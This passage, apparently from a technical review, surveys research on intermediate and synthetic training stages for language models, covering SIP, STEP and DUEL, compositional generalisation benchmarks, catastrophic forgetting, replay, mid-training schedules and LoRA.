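|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 0 | none | A |
| A | 1 or 2 | the same symbol | B |
| B | 0, 1 or 2 | the same symbol | B |

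Given 0021, the machine stays in state A for both zeros and writes nothing. The 2 moves it to state B, and it copies the 2 and the 1, so the output is 21.

Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024), in *SIP*, trained a language model to simulate such machines. They generated 40,000 random transducers with at most four states each, and five pairs of input and output strings per transducer. The model was ByT5-small, which has 300 million weights and reads text byte by byte. Its input had the form

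h₁, …, hₖ, x₁, …, xₙ

where each h is a vector describing one transition (such as "in state A, on reading 0, write nothing and stay in A") and each x is a symbol of the string. After this training, the model gave the right output 98% of the time for transducers it had not seen before.

A real target task doesn't come with a description of a transducer. For fine-tuning, Lindemann and colleagues replaced the description with a prefix of 50 adjustable vectors, initialized to the average of several real descriptions. They trained the prefix and the rest of the model together on the target examples. This way, fine-tuning can search for a description of the new task in a format the model has already learned to use.

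*Enhancing Structural Inductive Biases of Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Semantic Parsing and Beyond* (Lindemann, 2025) reports two structural tests, each on five new transducers. In the repetition test, the training strings visited any state only a few times, and the test strings visited states more often. In the combination test, certain pairs of adjacent transitions never occurred in the same training string but did occur in the test strings. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were exactly right.

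| Intermediate stage | More repetition | New combinations, mean | New combinations, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 47.4 | 57.5 |
| Removing duplicate symbols | 44.4 | 43.6 | 42.0 |
| Transducers without descriptions | 42.6 | 44.9 | 43.2 |
| SIP | 94.8 | 73.1 | 93.3 |
| SIP, fine-tuned without the prefix | 84.9 | 61.1 | 76.3 |

The mean and median for SIP on new combinations differ because one of the five tasks went badly.

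The stage without descriptions is a good control because it used the same strings and outputs as SIP. It barely helped, so practice with the format doesn't explain SIP's gain. Without a description, the model can't tell which transducer produced a given string, so it can't learn to follow descriptions. The control trained for one pass through the data and SIP for 20, but longer training made the control worse. Training the model to remove duplicates also did little here, although it recovered about two thirds of the benefit of ordinary pre-training in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

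Following a given rule may be easier than inferring one from examples, as SIP had to do in the structural tests above. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a model that was trained on randomly generated grammars, not on SCAN, and scored 99.6% on SCAN when given a specification of SCAN's grammar.

### How far do the gains reach?

SIP's synthetic strings had at most 35 symbols. Lindemann fine-tuned the model on strings of up to 15 symbols and tested it on much longer ones.

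| Intermediate stage | 40 to 70 symbols | 90 to 110 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 1.4 |
| SIP, synthetic strings of up to 35 symbols | 69.4 | 3.4 |
| SIP, with more training on strings of up to 110 | 92.8 | 81.5 |

The maximum string length the model could handle now depended more on the length of the synthetic strings than on the length of the target examples, but the model still could not handle strings of arbitrary length. This is useful because long synthetic strings can be easier to obtain than long target examples. Lindemann suspects that the model fails on the longest strings because the synthetic stage did not train the weights that represent large distances between symbols.

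Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, found a similar limit when they trained small models on two or more tasks at once. They trained models to add numbers of up to 16 digits and to do two parts of addition on numbers of up to 32 digits: adding each column without carrying, and marking where a carry occurs. Many of these models could then add numbers of up to 32 digits, but they did poorly on longer ones. Models trained on addition alone had trouble beyond 16 digits.

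Long inputs alone were not enough, since training on a longer task didn't help with long additions when that task was only to copy the first of the two numbers. Results varied considerably between random starts, even with identical data. Transfer also appeared in SmolLM-360M, a pre-trained language model, but these experiments don't show whether the transfer would persist if the model trained on the longer task first and then only on short additions.

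SIP's advantage shrank as the target became less like the synthetic transducers. On more complex transducers, which had 21 states and whose output could depend on later symbols, it added 4.4 points on repetition and 6.9 on new combinations. Lindemann also tested SIP on predicting the pronunciation of written words in seven languages, with 100 training examples each. SIP raised average accuracy from 14.8% to 30.6%, while training on a duplicate-removal task raised it to 26.1%. That gap of 4.5 points compares with 50 on the repetition test, but only loosely, because the pronunciation task tests learning from few examples, not structural generalisation. A model with further training on 7.2 million real pronunciations, mostly from other languages, reached 45.4%.

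### Rearranging sentences

The same researchers applied this approach to grammar in a method called STEP, described in *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (Lindemann, Koller and Titov, 2024). They ran a parser on 2.1 million web sentences to find how the words in each sentence depend on one another, then generated two random transformations per sentence, for about 4.2 million training examples.

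A transformation assigns one of 14 operations to each grammatical relation. For example, one transformation turns "Mary saw a cat" into "a cat saw ( nsubj Mary )" by moving the object to the front and putting the subject in labelled brackets. The model, T5-base, received the sentence and the list of operations but not the parse, so it had to identify the subject and object itself. The researchers alternated this training with T5's original pre-training task. For fine-tuning, they replaced the description of the transformation with a learned prefix, as with SIP.

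They also trained two simpler versions, one that predicts the parse itself and one that applies the same operation to every relation in a sentence. The table gives average accuracy on ATIS over five seeds.

| Intermediate stage | In-domain | Longer queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 32.0 |
| Predicting the parse | 84.9 | 27.5 |
| One operation for all relations | 82.9 | 30.4 |
| STEP | 84.2 | 38.4 |

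STEP lost 1.3 points in-domain, so that test alone would have given no reason to use it. The loss is small compared with the variation between seeds (standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.7), while the gain of 6.4 points on longer queries is harder to attribute to chance. Since the in-domain score did not rise, the gain counts as effective robustness. Both simpler versions of STEP scored below plain T5 on longer queries, so more training on grammar was not enough. A specialised parser scored 41.4 on the longer queries but only 76.6 in-domain.

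On SLOG, the overall score hides large gains and a large loss. These are averages over ten seeds.

| New structure | Number of categories | T5 | STEP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifiers in new positions | 4 | 79.5 | 87.5 | +8.0 |
| Novel gaps | 2 | 81.4 | 47.6 | −33.8 |
| Questions in new contexts | 5 | 82.4 | 84.8 | +2.4 |
| Recursion | 6 | 71.1 | 79.8 | +8.7 |
| All | 17 | 77.6 | 79.3 | +1.7 |

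A gap is the place in a sentence that a question word or relative pronoun refers back to, such as the one after "to" in "Who did the girl give the scarf to?". In one novel-gap category, the model trains on questions about subjects and direct objects, then has to interpret questions about indirect objects. Excluding the two gap categories raises STEP's average gain from 1.7 points to 6.4.

Lindemann and colleagues don't explain the loss on gaps, but their comparisons narrow down the cause. The version with one operation for all relations did about as badly as STEP (44.8), whereas predicting the parse raised the score to 86.8. The harm therefore seems to come from practising transformations, not from further training on parsed sentences. STEP's scores on gaps also had a standard deviation of 14.1 points between seeds, so the target data did little to determine how the model handled them.

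The gain on recursion extends to sentences with clauses nested inside one another, as in "the cat that the dog that the boy owned chased ran". STEP raised accuracy by 8 points on sentences with clauses nested at least five deep. Lindemann and colleagues found no evidence of even two levels of this nesting in the sentences used for the synthetic stage, so STEP probably did not learn it from direct examples.

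The notation of the answers may matter more than the intermediate stage. Lindemann and colleagues used a version of SLOG without variables, on which plain T5 scores 77.6. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) lists a score of 40.6 for T5 with the original notation, which numbers words by their position in the sentence. Longer sentences need higher numbers, which may be rare or absent in training. The scores come from separate studies, but the 37-point difference is more than 20 times STEP's overall gain. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) describes a similar result for COGS, where rewriting the formulas in an equivalent form raised structural scores from near zero to low but nonzero. Some errors that look like failures to understand sentence structure may therefore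 come from the difficulty of writing answers in an awkward notation.

### Do models reuse what they practised?

To test whether the SIP model internally tracks the state of the transducer, Lindemann trained a simple classifier to read the current state from the model's representation of each symbol. The classifier identified the whole sequence of states correctly for 93.9% of strings, compared with 7.1% for a classifier trained on the original ByT5.

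Lindemann then applied the same classifier, without retraining it, to models fine-tuned on new transducers from examples alone. The models answered correctly 98.6% of the time when the classifier recovered the right sequence of states, and 89.8% of the time when it did not. Fine-tuned models therefore seem to keep using the state tracking they learned in the synthetic stage.

The STEP researchers looked at attention heads, which determine which other positions each word draws information from. Some heads, which they call look-up heads, linked a word to the operation for its grammatical role. For example, when the model processed an object, one head attended to the part of the prefix that describes what to do with objects.

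After the model was fine-tuned on ten new synthetic transformations, blocking the relevant look-up heads from reading the prefix lowered accuracy by 30 points on average. Blocking random look-up heads lowered it by less than one point. The fine-tuned models had therefore reused the relevant heads, even though fine-tuning could have changed every weight.

They repeated the experiment on three more realistic rewriting tasks with 100 training examples each, this time blocking all the look-up heads.

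| Target task | T5, % exactly right | STEP, % exactly right | Did blocking look-up heads do more harm than blocking random heads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active to passive | 40.2 | 57.9 | Yes |
| Emphasise an adjective | 7.3 | 10.9 | Yes |
| Emphasise a verb | 3.5 | 3.4 | No |

Emphasising a verb turns "profits may dip" into "the dipping of profits may happen", for example. This was the only one of the three tasks where STEP neither improved accuracy nor relied especially on its look-up heads. Lindemann and colleagues suggest that the model had difficulty reusing the synthetic transformations on this task.

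Of the three explanations of intermediate-task gains, skill transfer best fits these results. If STEP only made fine-tuning more reliable, we would not particularly expect the gains to accompany the use of these heads. But the experiment covered only three tasks, and it shows that the fine-tuned models use the heads, not that the heads cause the gains. The researchers also did not report blocking heads on ATIS or SLOG, so it is unclear whether the same mechanism produces the structural gains.

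### Training the encoder and decoder on different data

Zhu and colleagues used existing datasets as intermediate tasks but changed how the model learns from them. T5 has an encoder, which represents the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Their method, DUEL, divides the intermediate data into a set s and a set s̃ with different combinations or longer examples. With θ for the encoder's weights and φ for the decoder's, it alternates between two kinds of update:

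φ ← φ + α · (1/N) · Σ ∇φ log p(y | x; θ, φ), summed over N examples (x, y) from s

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ ∇θ log p(y | x; θ, φ), summed over N examples (x, y) from s̃

Here α is the step size, and p(y | x; θ, φ) is the probability the model gives to the right output y for input x. The decoder never trains on s̃, so the encoder has to represent the new combinations in a way the decoder can already use. Before fine-tuning on the target, Zhu and colleagues keep the encoder and reset T5's decoder to its pre-trained weights.

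Ordinary intermediate training updates both parts on all the data, so it serves as a control that uses the same examples. The table shows T5-base's accuracy on the structural tests for the targets.

| Intermediate task → target | No extra stage | Ordinary intermediate training | DUEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN → GeoQuery, new combinations | 52.5 | 54.3 | 57.8 |
| COGS → GeoQuery, new combinations | 52.5 | 52.5 | 53.8 |
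| GeoQuery → SCAN, new combinations | 15.4 | 16.9 | 21.3 |
| SCAN → GeoQuery, longer questions | 38.6 | 39.1 | 45.0 |
| GeoQuery → COGS, new structures | 2.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

The improvement depends on how DUEL divides the data. With a standard division of SCAN, in which the two parts, s and s̃, come from the same distribution, accuracy on new combinations in GeoQuery was 51.6%, lower than with no extra stage. On longer questions, accuracy was 45.0% when SCAN was divided by length and 40.0% when it was divided by combination. GeoQuery's test set has 440 questions, so the 3.5-point gain on new combinations over ordinary training is only about 15 more correct answers.

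DUEL hardly helped with new structures in COGS. To make the intermediate task as similar as possible, Zhu and colleagues created ten copies of COGS with different nouns, names and verbs. For example, "Emma ate the ring beside a bed" became "Trudy consumed the hoop beside a layer". After DUEL training on one, five or ten copies, structural accuracy on the original COGS was at most 5.2%, even though the model averaged 79.3% on the structural examples in the copies.

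Zhu and colleagues could not explain this. One possibility is that replacing the decoder discards most of what the model has learned about writing formulas for the new structures, and the replacement decoder then trains only on formulas for the old ones. SIP and STEP keep the whole model. The copies use the same kind of formula as the target, so repeating the experiment while keeping the trained decoder would show whether this difference matters.

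### Earlier training on other languages, code and proteins

In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) asked how closely the original pre-training data must resemble the target. Orhan fine-tuned networks with different kinds of pre-training on SCAN and COGS and compared them with networks trained from scratch. The scores are averages over seven SCAN tests, including one for length, and over the COGS generalisation set.

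| Network and earlier training | SCAN average | SCAN length | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, from scratch | 59.4 | 12.8 | 62.7 |
| Translation model, German to French | 70.6 | 15.0 | 83.4 |
| T5-base, from scratch | 43.3 | 7.5 | 32.3 |
| T5-base, mainly English text | 65.2 | 13.5 | 83.3 |
| T5-base, 101 languages, under 5% English | 56.1 | 10.7 | 83.4 |
| T5-base, mostly program code | 66.4 | 5.0 | 82.6 |
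| T5-base, protein sequences | 32.5 | 11.6 | 16.1 |

Both target tasks use English, but a model trained on German and French improved on both. Pre-training mostly on code worked about as well as on English, although the code data contained some natural language. Training on proteins mostly hurt performance. At this model size, it lowered both average scores. With 3 billion weights, it lowered the COGS score from 15.5 to 0.0 but raised the SCAN score from 3.3 to 28.9. The protein models were also at a disadvantage because they had to learn new embeddings for English words during fine-tuning.

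The averages are weaker evidence of structural generalisation than they appear. About 60% of T5-base's gain on SCAN came from one test that mainly requires substituting a single word. On the length test, the code model did worse than the same network trained from scratch, and the protein model did better. All the successful models scored just under 85.7 on COGS, which a model can do without succeeding on any new structures.

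Orhan also suggested that pre-training may help partly by giving the weights a better scale. Other researchers had found that adjusting the scale of the word embeddings and using a different representation of position greatly improved networks trained from scratch. So these results don't show how much of the benefit comes from knowledge shared between languages and how much from a better starting point.

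### Does the problem remain in large decoder models?

Most current language models are decoder-only and much larger than T5-base, but the problem remains, at least in the fine-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion weights tested in 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on several of the same benchmarks. With ordinary supervised training, the models scored 11.9% and 18.4% on SCAN's length test. T5-base, with about a thirtieth of the weights, scored 13.5% in Orhan's study. Training with rewards for correct answers helped somewhat, but the best score was only 23.4%.

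On COGS, the two models scored 81.1% and 82.1% after supervised training, but a model could reach either score without any success on new structures. Wei reports a LLaMA model's accuracy on SLOG by nesting depth, again in the original notation. On clauses nested inside "that" clauses, accuracy was 98.1% at depth three but 12.1% at depths of five to twelve. On clauses nested in the middle of a sentence, it fell from 50.7% to zero.

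In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can combine skills they learned separately. They trained Qwen3-4B to carry out single operations on data structures, such as inserting a number into a list, and tested it on sequences of operations. They trained another copy directly on short sequences. Both copies were rewarded for correct answers and trained for the same number of training steps. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths up to 30.

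Training on single operations improved those operations but transferred poorly to sequences, while training on sequences improved performance on sequences and usually preserved or improved performance on single operations. OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern when the task mixed insertions and deletions. The difference was greatest on a task where the model had to work through several branches and then combine their results. Training on single operations left accuracy there near zero on larger problems. Training on the whole task worked much better, but accuracy still fell quickly with length.

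He and colleagues attribute part of this to accumulating errors. If a model performs each operation correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 30 operations without a mistake only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). They also point out that earlier operations create situations that may not occur in the single-operation training data. Both problems are reasons for a synthetic intermediate task to include whole sequences as well as isolated steps. The study had no second stage of training on a target task, so it doesn't show whether practice on single operations would make sequences easier to learn later.

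There is less evidence about the largest models. *COGITAO* (2025) tested existing models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on transformations of coloured grids, without adding an intermediate fine-tuning stage. The models did reasonably well on familiar combinations, but their accuracy dropped sharply on new ones. They did better when the instructions gave the transformations descriptive names, such as "rotate90", instead of arbitrary codes. Newer models have since replaced both o3 and Gemini 3 Pro.

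SIP and STEP don't seem to have been tested on a large decoder model in published work. Lindemann and colleagues see no reason why either method should work less well on one, but a larger model may already have learned some of what it would gain from the synthetic stage. It would be useful to fine-tune such a model on ATIS or SLOG with and without that stage and report results for each kind of structure separately, since STEP's losses on novel gaps were barely visible in the overall average.

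## How does an extra training stage damage a model, and can this be prevented?

STEP lost 34 points on novel gaps after a stage meant to improve its grammar. Wen, Staub and Singla (2026) report a larger example of harm in *TURTLEAI*. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, which handles both images and text, to write Python code that reproduces a geometric picture. Other models generated the 738,126 training examples, starting from ten made by hand. The table shows success rates on 102 tasks from a website that teaches children programming, and on two tests of ordinary Python.

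| Model | Drawing tasks | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 1.0 → 28.4 | 70.7 → 28.0 | 55.3 → 33.1 |
| 72 billion weights | 11.8 → 35.3 | 85.4 → 67.7 | 77.5 → 73.5 |

The training answers were Python programs, so the models got worse at something closely related to what they had practised. The larger model lost less, even though it made two passes through the training data and the smaller model made only one. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) similarly reports that a translation model with 0.6 billion weights forgot fewer language pairs than one with 0.2 billion. It also reports that more fine-tuning data led to more forgetting.

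Some of the loss in coding ability may come from a bad habit rather than missing knowledge. The training answers describe a picture and then define a function that moves a drawing cursor. A model that answers this way when asked to sort a list will fail, even if it still knows how to sort. A short round of training on ordinary code should fix such a habit, but Wen and colleagues did not try this. The difference matters for an intermediate task because the target stage might correct the habit anyway.

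### How forgetting happens

A network uses the same weights for many tasks, but during a new training stage the loss measures only errors on the new data, not the effect of the weight changes on older abilities.

Liu and colleagues express this as a bound. Let g_old and g_new be the gradients of the loss on the old and new data, and η the step size. One training step raises the old loss by at most

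−η (g_old · g_new) + ½ L η² |g_new|²

where L measures how sharply the old loss can curve. If both tasks call for similar changes to the weights, the product g_old · g_new is positive and the old loss can fall. If they call for opposite changes, the product is negative and learning the new task tends to damage the old one. The second term allows some damage even when the tasks are unrelated, and more when the steps are large.

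Over a whole stage, the second terms add up to at most L η times the difference between the starting loss on the new task and the lowest possible loss. A model that is already fairly good at the target task can therefore be damaged less while learning it. This is an argument for an intermediate stage, but the bound covers only the target stage. It leaves out any damage from the intermediate stage itself, such as to the word-order skills that QQP and SocialIQA seemed to damage in RoBERTa.

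### How a new output layer distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a different kind of damage, which starts with the new output layer's random weights. Early in training this layer makes large errors, and full fine-tuning reduces them by changing the output layer and the layers beneath it at the same time. The lower layers' features, the numbers they compute from an input, shift to suit an output layer that is still far from right, but only for the kinds of input in the training data.

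The argument is easiest to follow in a linear model that predicts v · Bx, where B maps the input x to features and v is the output layer. Training cannot change how B maps a direction absent from the training inputs, as in the logistic regression of Cohen-Wang and colleagues.

Suppose the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pre-training has already found the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂. The output layer is a single weight that starts at 0 and only has to reach 2. In the target training data, however, x₂ is always 0.

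1. Each update changes the output weight and the feature's coefficient for x₁. It never changes the coefficient for x₂, which stays at 1.
2. Training stops when the output weight times the coefficient for x₁ equals 2. With very small steps, the square of that coefficient minus the square of the output weight stays constant, here at 1. Training therefore ends with an output weight of about 1.25 and a coefficient of about 1.60.
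3. The model now predicts 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. It is perfect in-domain, but when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it answers 1.25 instead of 2.

If the output layer trains alone first, it reaches 2 and no error remains. Full fine-tuning afterwards therefore changes nothing, and the model is right everywhere.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. If the pre-trained features are good enough, the output layer starts out wrong and the test inputs contain directions missing from the training data, then the out-of-domain error of full fine-tuning stays above a positive minimum throughout training. The minimum rises with the starting error of the output layer, which they define as

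φ² = |(v₀ · v*)² − (v* · v*)²|

where v₀ is the starting output layer and v* the ideal one. Stopping early doesn't help, because the minimum applies at every step.

They tested the idea on image classifiers, with six training datasets and ten out-of-domain test sets. For example, one classifier was trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe.

| What trains (average accuracy) | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
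|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Output layer first, then all layers | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Training only the output layer beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten out-of-domain sets. As the theory predicts, the two exceptions were the sets built to resemble the training data closely. Even when Kumar and colleagues used out-of-domain data to choose the stopping point, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3, compared with 67.1 for training the output layer alone.

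The averages make the trade-off look more uniform than it is. Three of the ten test sets account for almost 90% of the 6.9-point gap between the first two rows. On one of them, DomainNet, training only the output layer was also better in-domain, so there was no trade-off.

The direct evidence of distortion is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. On one dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-domain images by 0.0188 on average and those of out-of-domain images by 0.0167. This is the predicted order, but the difference is small. Training the output layer first cut both distances to about 0.001, so this remedy might work simply because it changes the model less.

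### Does a second new output layer double the harm?

Standard intermediate fine-tuning adds a random output layer twice. Kumar and colleagues did not analyse this case, so the following is an inference from their model. The invented example now includes an intermediate task whose right answer is also 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the intermediate stage always trains all the weights together. The table shows the final prediction for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, which should be 2.

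| Intermediate training data | Target stage trains everything together | Target stage trains the output layer first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Only x₁ varies | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| x₁ and x₂ both vary | 1.57 | 2.00 |

In the linear model, an intermediate stage can therefore either add to the damage or reduce it. An intermediate task as narrow as the target adds a second distortion in the same direction. Training the output layer first in the target stage can't undo the distortion from the intermediate stage, which has already happened. A broader intermediate task strengthens the feature evenly, so the new output weight has less far to grow and the target stage does less harm. This is a best case because the two tasks share the same right answer.

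A generated dataset with a dozen sentence templates is closer to the narrow case, and MNLI, which draws on ten kinds of source, is closer to the broad one. A direct test would be to train the output layer before the rest of the model in neither stage, one stage or both, and compare out-of-domain scores.

Liu and colleagues found some indirect evidence that the second stage is gentler after mid-training. When models were mid-trained on code, their final layer changed less during fine-tuning than in models without mid-training. But these models, like most current language models, generate text and keep the same output layer throughout, so the problem of a random output layer doesn't arise.

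A new stage can start roughly even when the model keeps its output layer. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that the loss jumped during the first few steps of fine-tuning, especially at high learning rates, then fell below its starting point. The higher rates still gave the best final models, so an early jump in loss isn't necessarily harmful.

### Mixing in earlier data

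Replay means mixing data from an earlier stage into the current one. Researchers usually do this to prevent forgetting, as Geva and colleagues did when they kept training GenBERT to fill in hidden words. Kotha and Liang found that replay can also improve performance on the new task.

They trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million distinct tokens came from the target domain. They repeated the target data many times and kept the total number of steps fixed by shortening the first stage whenever they added replay. They measured the benefit of replay as data efficiency, where a value of 1.87 means training without replay would need 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same loss.

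| Target data | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in mid-training | Mid-training with the best mix of replay and early target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Program code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

The first column of results is relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and the other two are relative to mid-training without replay. Replay mattered most when the first stage contained no target data. In the code experiments, replay stopped helping once three quarters of the target data had moved to the first stage.

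Kotha and Liang then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion weights. Mixing in general instruction data raised success at navigating websites by up to 4.5%, from a baseline of 32.86%, and mixing in general web text raised accuracy on questions in Basque by up to 2%. In these runs replay added training steps instead of replacing them, so it required more computation, and training takes twice as long if half of the steps are replay.

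It is unclear why training on the old data again (replay) helps with the new data. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay reduces the jump in loss or gives the model more time to recover from it. It may also keep the model from overfitting to a few examples. In a linear regression simulation, replay reduced overfitting, but penalising large weights worked better. In their experiments on language models, a similar penalty, weight decay, helped little.

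How the stages were joined made a larger difference than replay. In the fine-tuning version, the learning rate fell gradually in the first stage, then the optimiser was reset and the rate rose again. The mid-training version used one continuous schedule with no reset and lowered the rate only in the last tenth of training. Even without replay, the mid-training version was 2.8 times as data-efficient for instructions, 6.4 times for mathematics and 9.9 times for code. The experiment changed the schedule and the reset together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of resetting the optimiser, but that step of the standard recipe is worth testing. Most users can't copy the continuous version, because developers usually release models after the learning rate has fallen and without the optimiser's state.

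Replay protects only the abilities that the replayed data exercise. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) mid-trained Granite-3.3, an IBM model with 8 billion weights, on about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code and general web text, in passages of at most 8,192 tokens. The model's score on RULER, a test of finding information in long inputs, fell from 59.1 to 6.5 with 128,000-token inputs but rose from 85.8 to 89.0 with 8,000-token inputs. The general text preserved much of the model's general knowledge but did not train it on long inputs.

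The average of six general tests would not have revealed a problem either. It stayed at 66.2 even though the HellaSwag score fell from 83.5 to 78.1, because the school mathematics score rose by 17 points.

### Changing the data gradually or suddenly

Liu and colleagues compared mid-training mixtures, which introduce new data gradually, with a sudden switch to specialised data alone. After either kind of mid-training, they fine-tuned the model on a small target dataset and measured its loss (lower is better) on that task and on ordinary web text.

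| Model and target | No mid-training, target / web | Mixed data, target / web | Sudden switch, target / web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million weights, code | 2.656 / 6.152 | 2.504 / 6.032 | 2.530 / 6.109 |
| 70 million weights, maths | 1.384 / 6.353 | 1.339 / 6.358 | 1.383 / 6.376 |
| 160 million weights, code | 2.314 / 5.254 | 2.134 / 5.079 | 2.219 / 5.369 |
| 160 million weights, maths | 1.163 / 5.308 | 1.114 / 5.230 | 1.159 / 5.326 |

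Mixing beat the sudden switch in all four cases on both measures. In the code experiments, the mixed models trained on 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens onwards, while the others switched suddenly to code at 83 billion of 128 billion tokens. The models that switched suddenly did worse despite training on about twice as much code. But they started on code later, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of mixing from the benefit of starting early.

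A second experiment separately varied when code was added to the training data and how much of the mixture was code. When code was added early, a mixture with 80% code gave the best results on the coding task, but when it was added at 105 billion tokens, 80% did much worse than 10%. A gradual change therefore matters most late in training, which is when intermediate fine-tuning takes place.

The added data also had to suit the target. In a model with 1 billion weights, mid-training on code lowered the loss on a code target from 2.174 to 1.888, while mid-training on mathematics, instructions, general knowledge or better web text left it practically unchanged.

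Runwal and colleagues' results seem to contradict the advice to start early. They applied the same mid-training to a model with 3 billion weights at three points in its pre-training. The model scored 9.4 and 10.0 on a set of competition mathematics problems when mid-training came at the two earlier points, and 23.6 when it came after training on long texts. They caution that the last checkpoint may have been a better model to start from. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every model the same total number of tokens, but their timing experiments used models with at most 160 million weights.

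### Will the target stage erase the intermediate skill?

Even a successful intermediate stage is useless if the target stage overwrites what the model learned from it. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, studied this by training models in three stages. In one experiment, models with 135 million weights trained on web text, then on text about music until they stopped improving, then on text about chemistry. Some models had already seen part of the music data during the first stage.

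Right after the music stage, all the models predicted music text about equally well, but after the chemistry stage, those with early exposure had forgotten less about music. A good score at the end of an intermediate stage therefore doesn't show how much of the skill will last.

Early exposure also gave some models more music training in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a version in which every model saw each music text exactly once. Keeping all the music texts for the second stage gave the best results right after that stage, but moving some of them into the first stage gave better results after the models were trained on chemistry.

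They explain this with a two-layer linear network, in which the strength of each feature is the product of two weights, one from each layer. If both weights are zero, changing either one alone has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the feature never develops. A network trained on no music in the first stage has no features specific to music. It can learn music only by altering features it also uses for other text, and chemistry training then changes those again. Early exposure creates separate music features that chemistry text never activates, so chemistry training cannot overwrite them. A small amount of music can be enough, because the network learns the feature once αβ passes a threshold, where α is music's share of the data and β is the feature's strength. Real networks seldom have weights of exactly zero, so the effect should be less absolute in practice.

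Few people who fine-tune a model can change its pre-training. Feng and colleagues also tried two changes to the middle stage: replaying 1% general text and using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Both improved the balance between keeping the old skill and learning the new one. In a model with 1 billion weights, replay did less to preserve the middle skill but still helped preserve general ability. All these results are losses on text, so it is unclear how much scores on actual tasks would change.

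### Small added modules

LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, which seems likely to protect against forgetting. It adds a product UV to a layer's weight matrix W, so the layer computes with W + UV, and it trains only the narrow matrices U and V. If W is 4,000 by 4,000 and U and V have an inner dimension of 128, training adjusts about 1 million numbers instead of 16 million.

Wen and colleagues used LoRA with this inner width, and their smaller model still lost 43 points on HumanEval+. Keeping W fixed does not preserve the model's behaviour, because the layer adds UV for every input, including ordinary coding questions as well as drawing tasks. Removing the modules would restore the original model, but it would also remove what the model learned during the stage. Wen and colleagues did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, so LoRA may still have prevented a larger loss.

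Runwal and colleagues tried to repair Granite's handling of long inputs by training the mid-trained model for 1,000 more steps on long texts, including code with long explanations. They compared updating all the weights with updating only the attention layers.

| Granite-3.3 | RULER, 128,000 tokens | Code | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.1 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 22.6 |
| After mid-training on maths and code | 6.5 | 10.7 | 45.0 | 19.0 |
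| Then long texts, attention layers only | 36.3 | 19.7 | 45.4 | 17.9 |
| Then long texts, all weights | 38.4 | 25.5 | 42.6 | 14.5 |

Restricting the update gave smaller gains on long inputs and code, but it also did less harm to mathematics and science.

### Averaging the weights before and after

Weight averaging needs no further training. It combines each weight of the model before a stage with the same weight afterwards:

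θ_average = a · θ_before + (1 − a) · θ_after

Runwal and colleagues used a = 0.15 on the mid-trained Granite model. This raised its RULER score at 128,000 tokens only from 6.5 to 11.3. Its science score rose from 19.0 to 22.2, regaining most of what it had lost, but its mathematics score fell from 45.0 to 42.1.

Averaging was more useful as a step before repairing the model with long-text training. After this training, which updated all the weights, the averaged model scored 42.2 on RULER, compared with 38.4 without averaging. It also did as well on code and slightly better on mathematics and science. It recovered only about two thirds of what had been lost in mid-training, however, and its science score of 15.8 was still below the original 22.6.

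## Does it matter whether the intermediate stage uses imitation or reward?

A language model can learn from generated problems by copying worked solutions, or by trying its own answers and being rewarded for correct ones. In most direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026, reward training carried over better to other tasks. Copying did about as well, or better, when researchers gave the model more varied solutions or trained it for longer. Most of these studies tested the model right after the intermediate stage, so it is less clear how much of the difference would remain after training on a target task.

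### Two ways to train on a generated problem

Copying is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the method behind most of the results so far. For a problem x with a worked solution y*, the loss is

L = −log p(y* | x)

where p(y* | x) is the probability the model gives to that exact solution. The model gets no credit for a different solution, even a correct one.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same problem. Answer i, with reward rᵢ, gets the weight

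Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)
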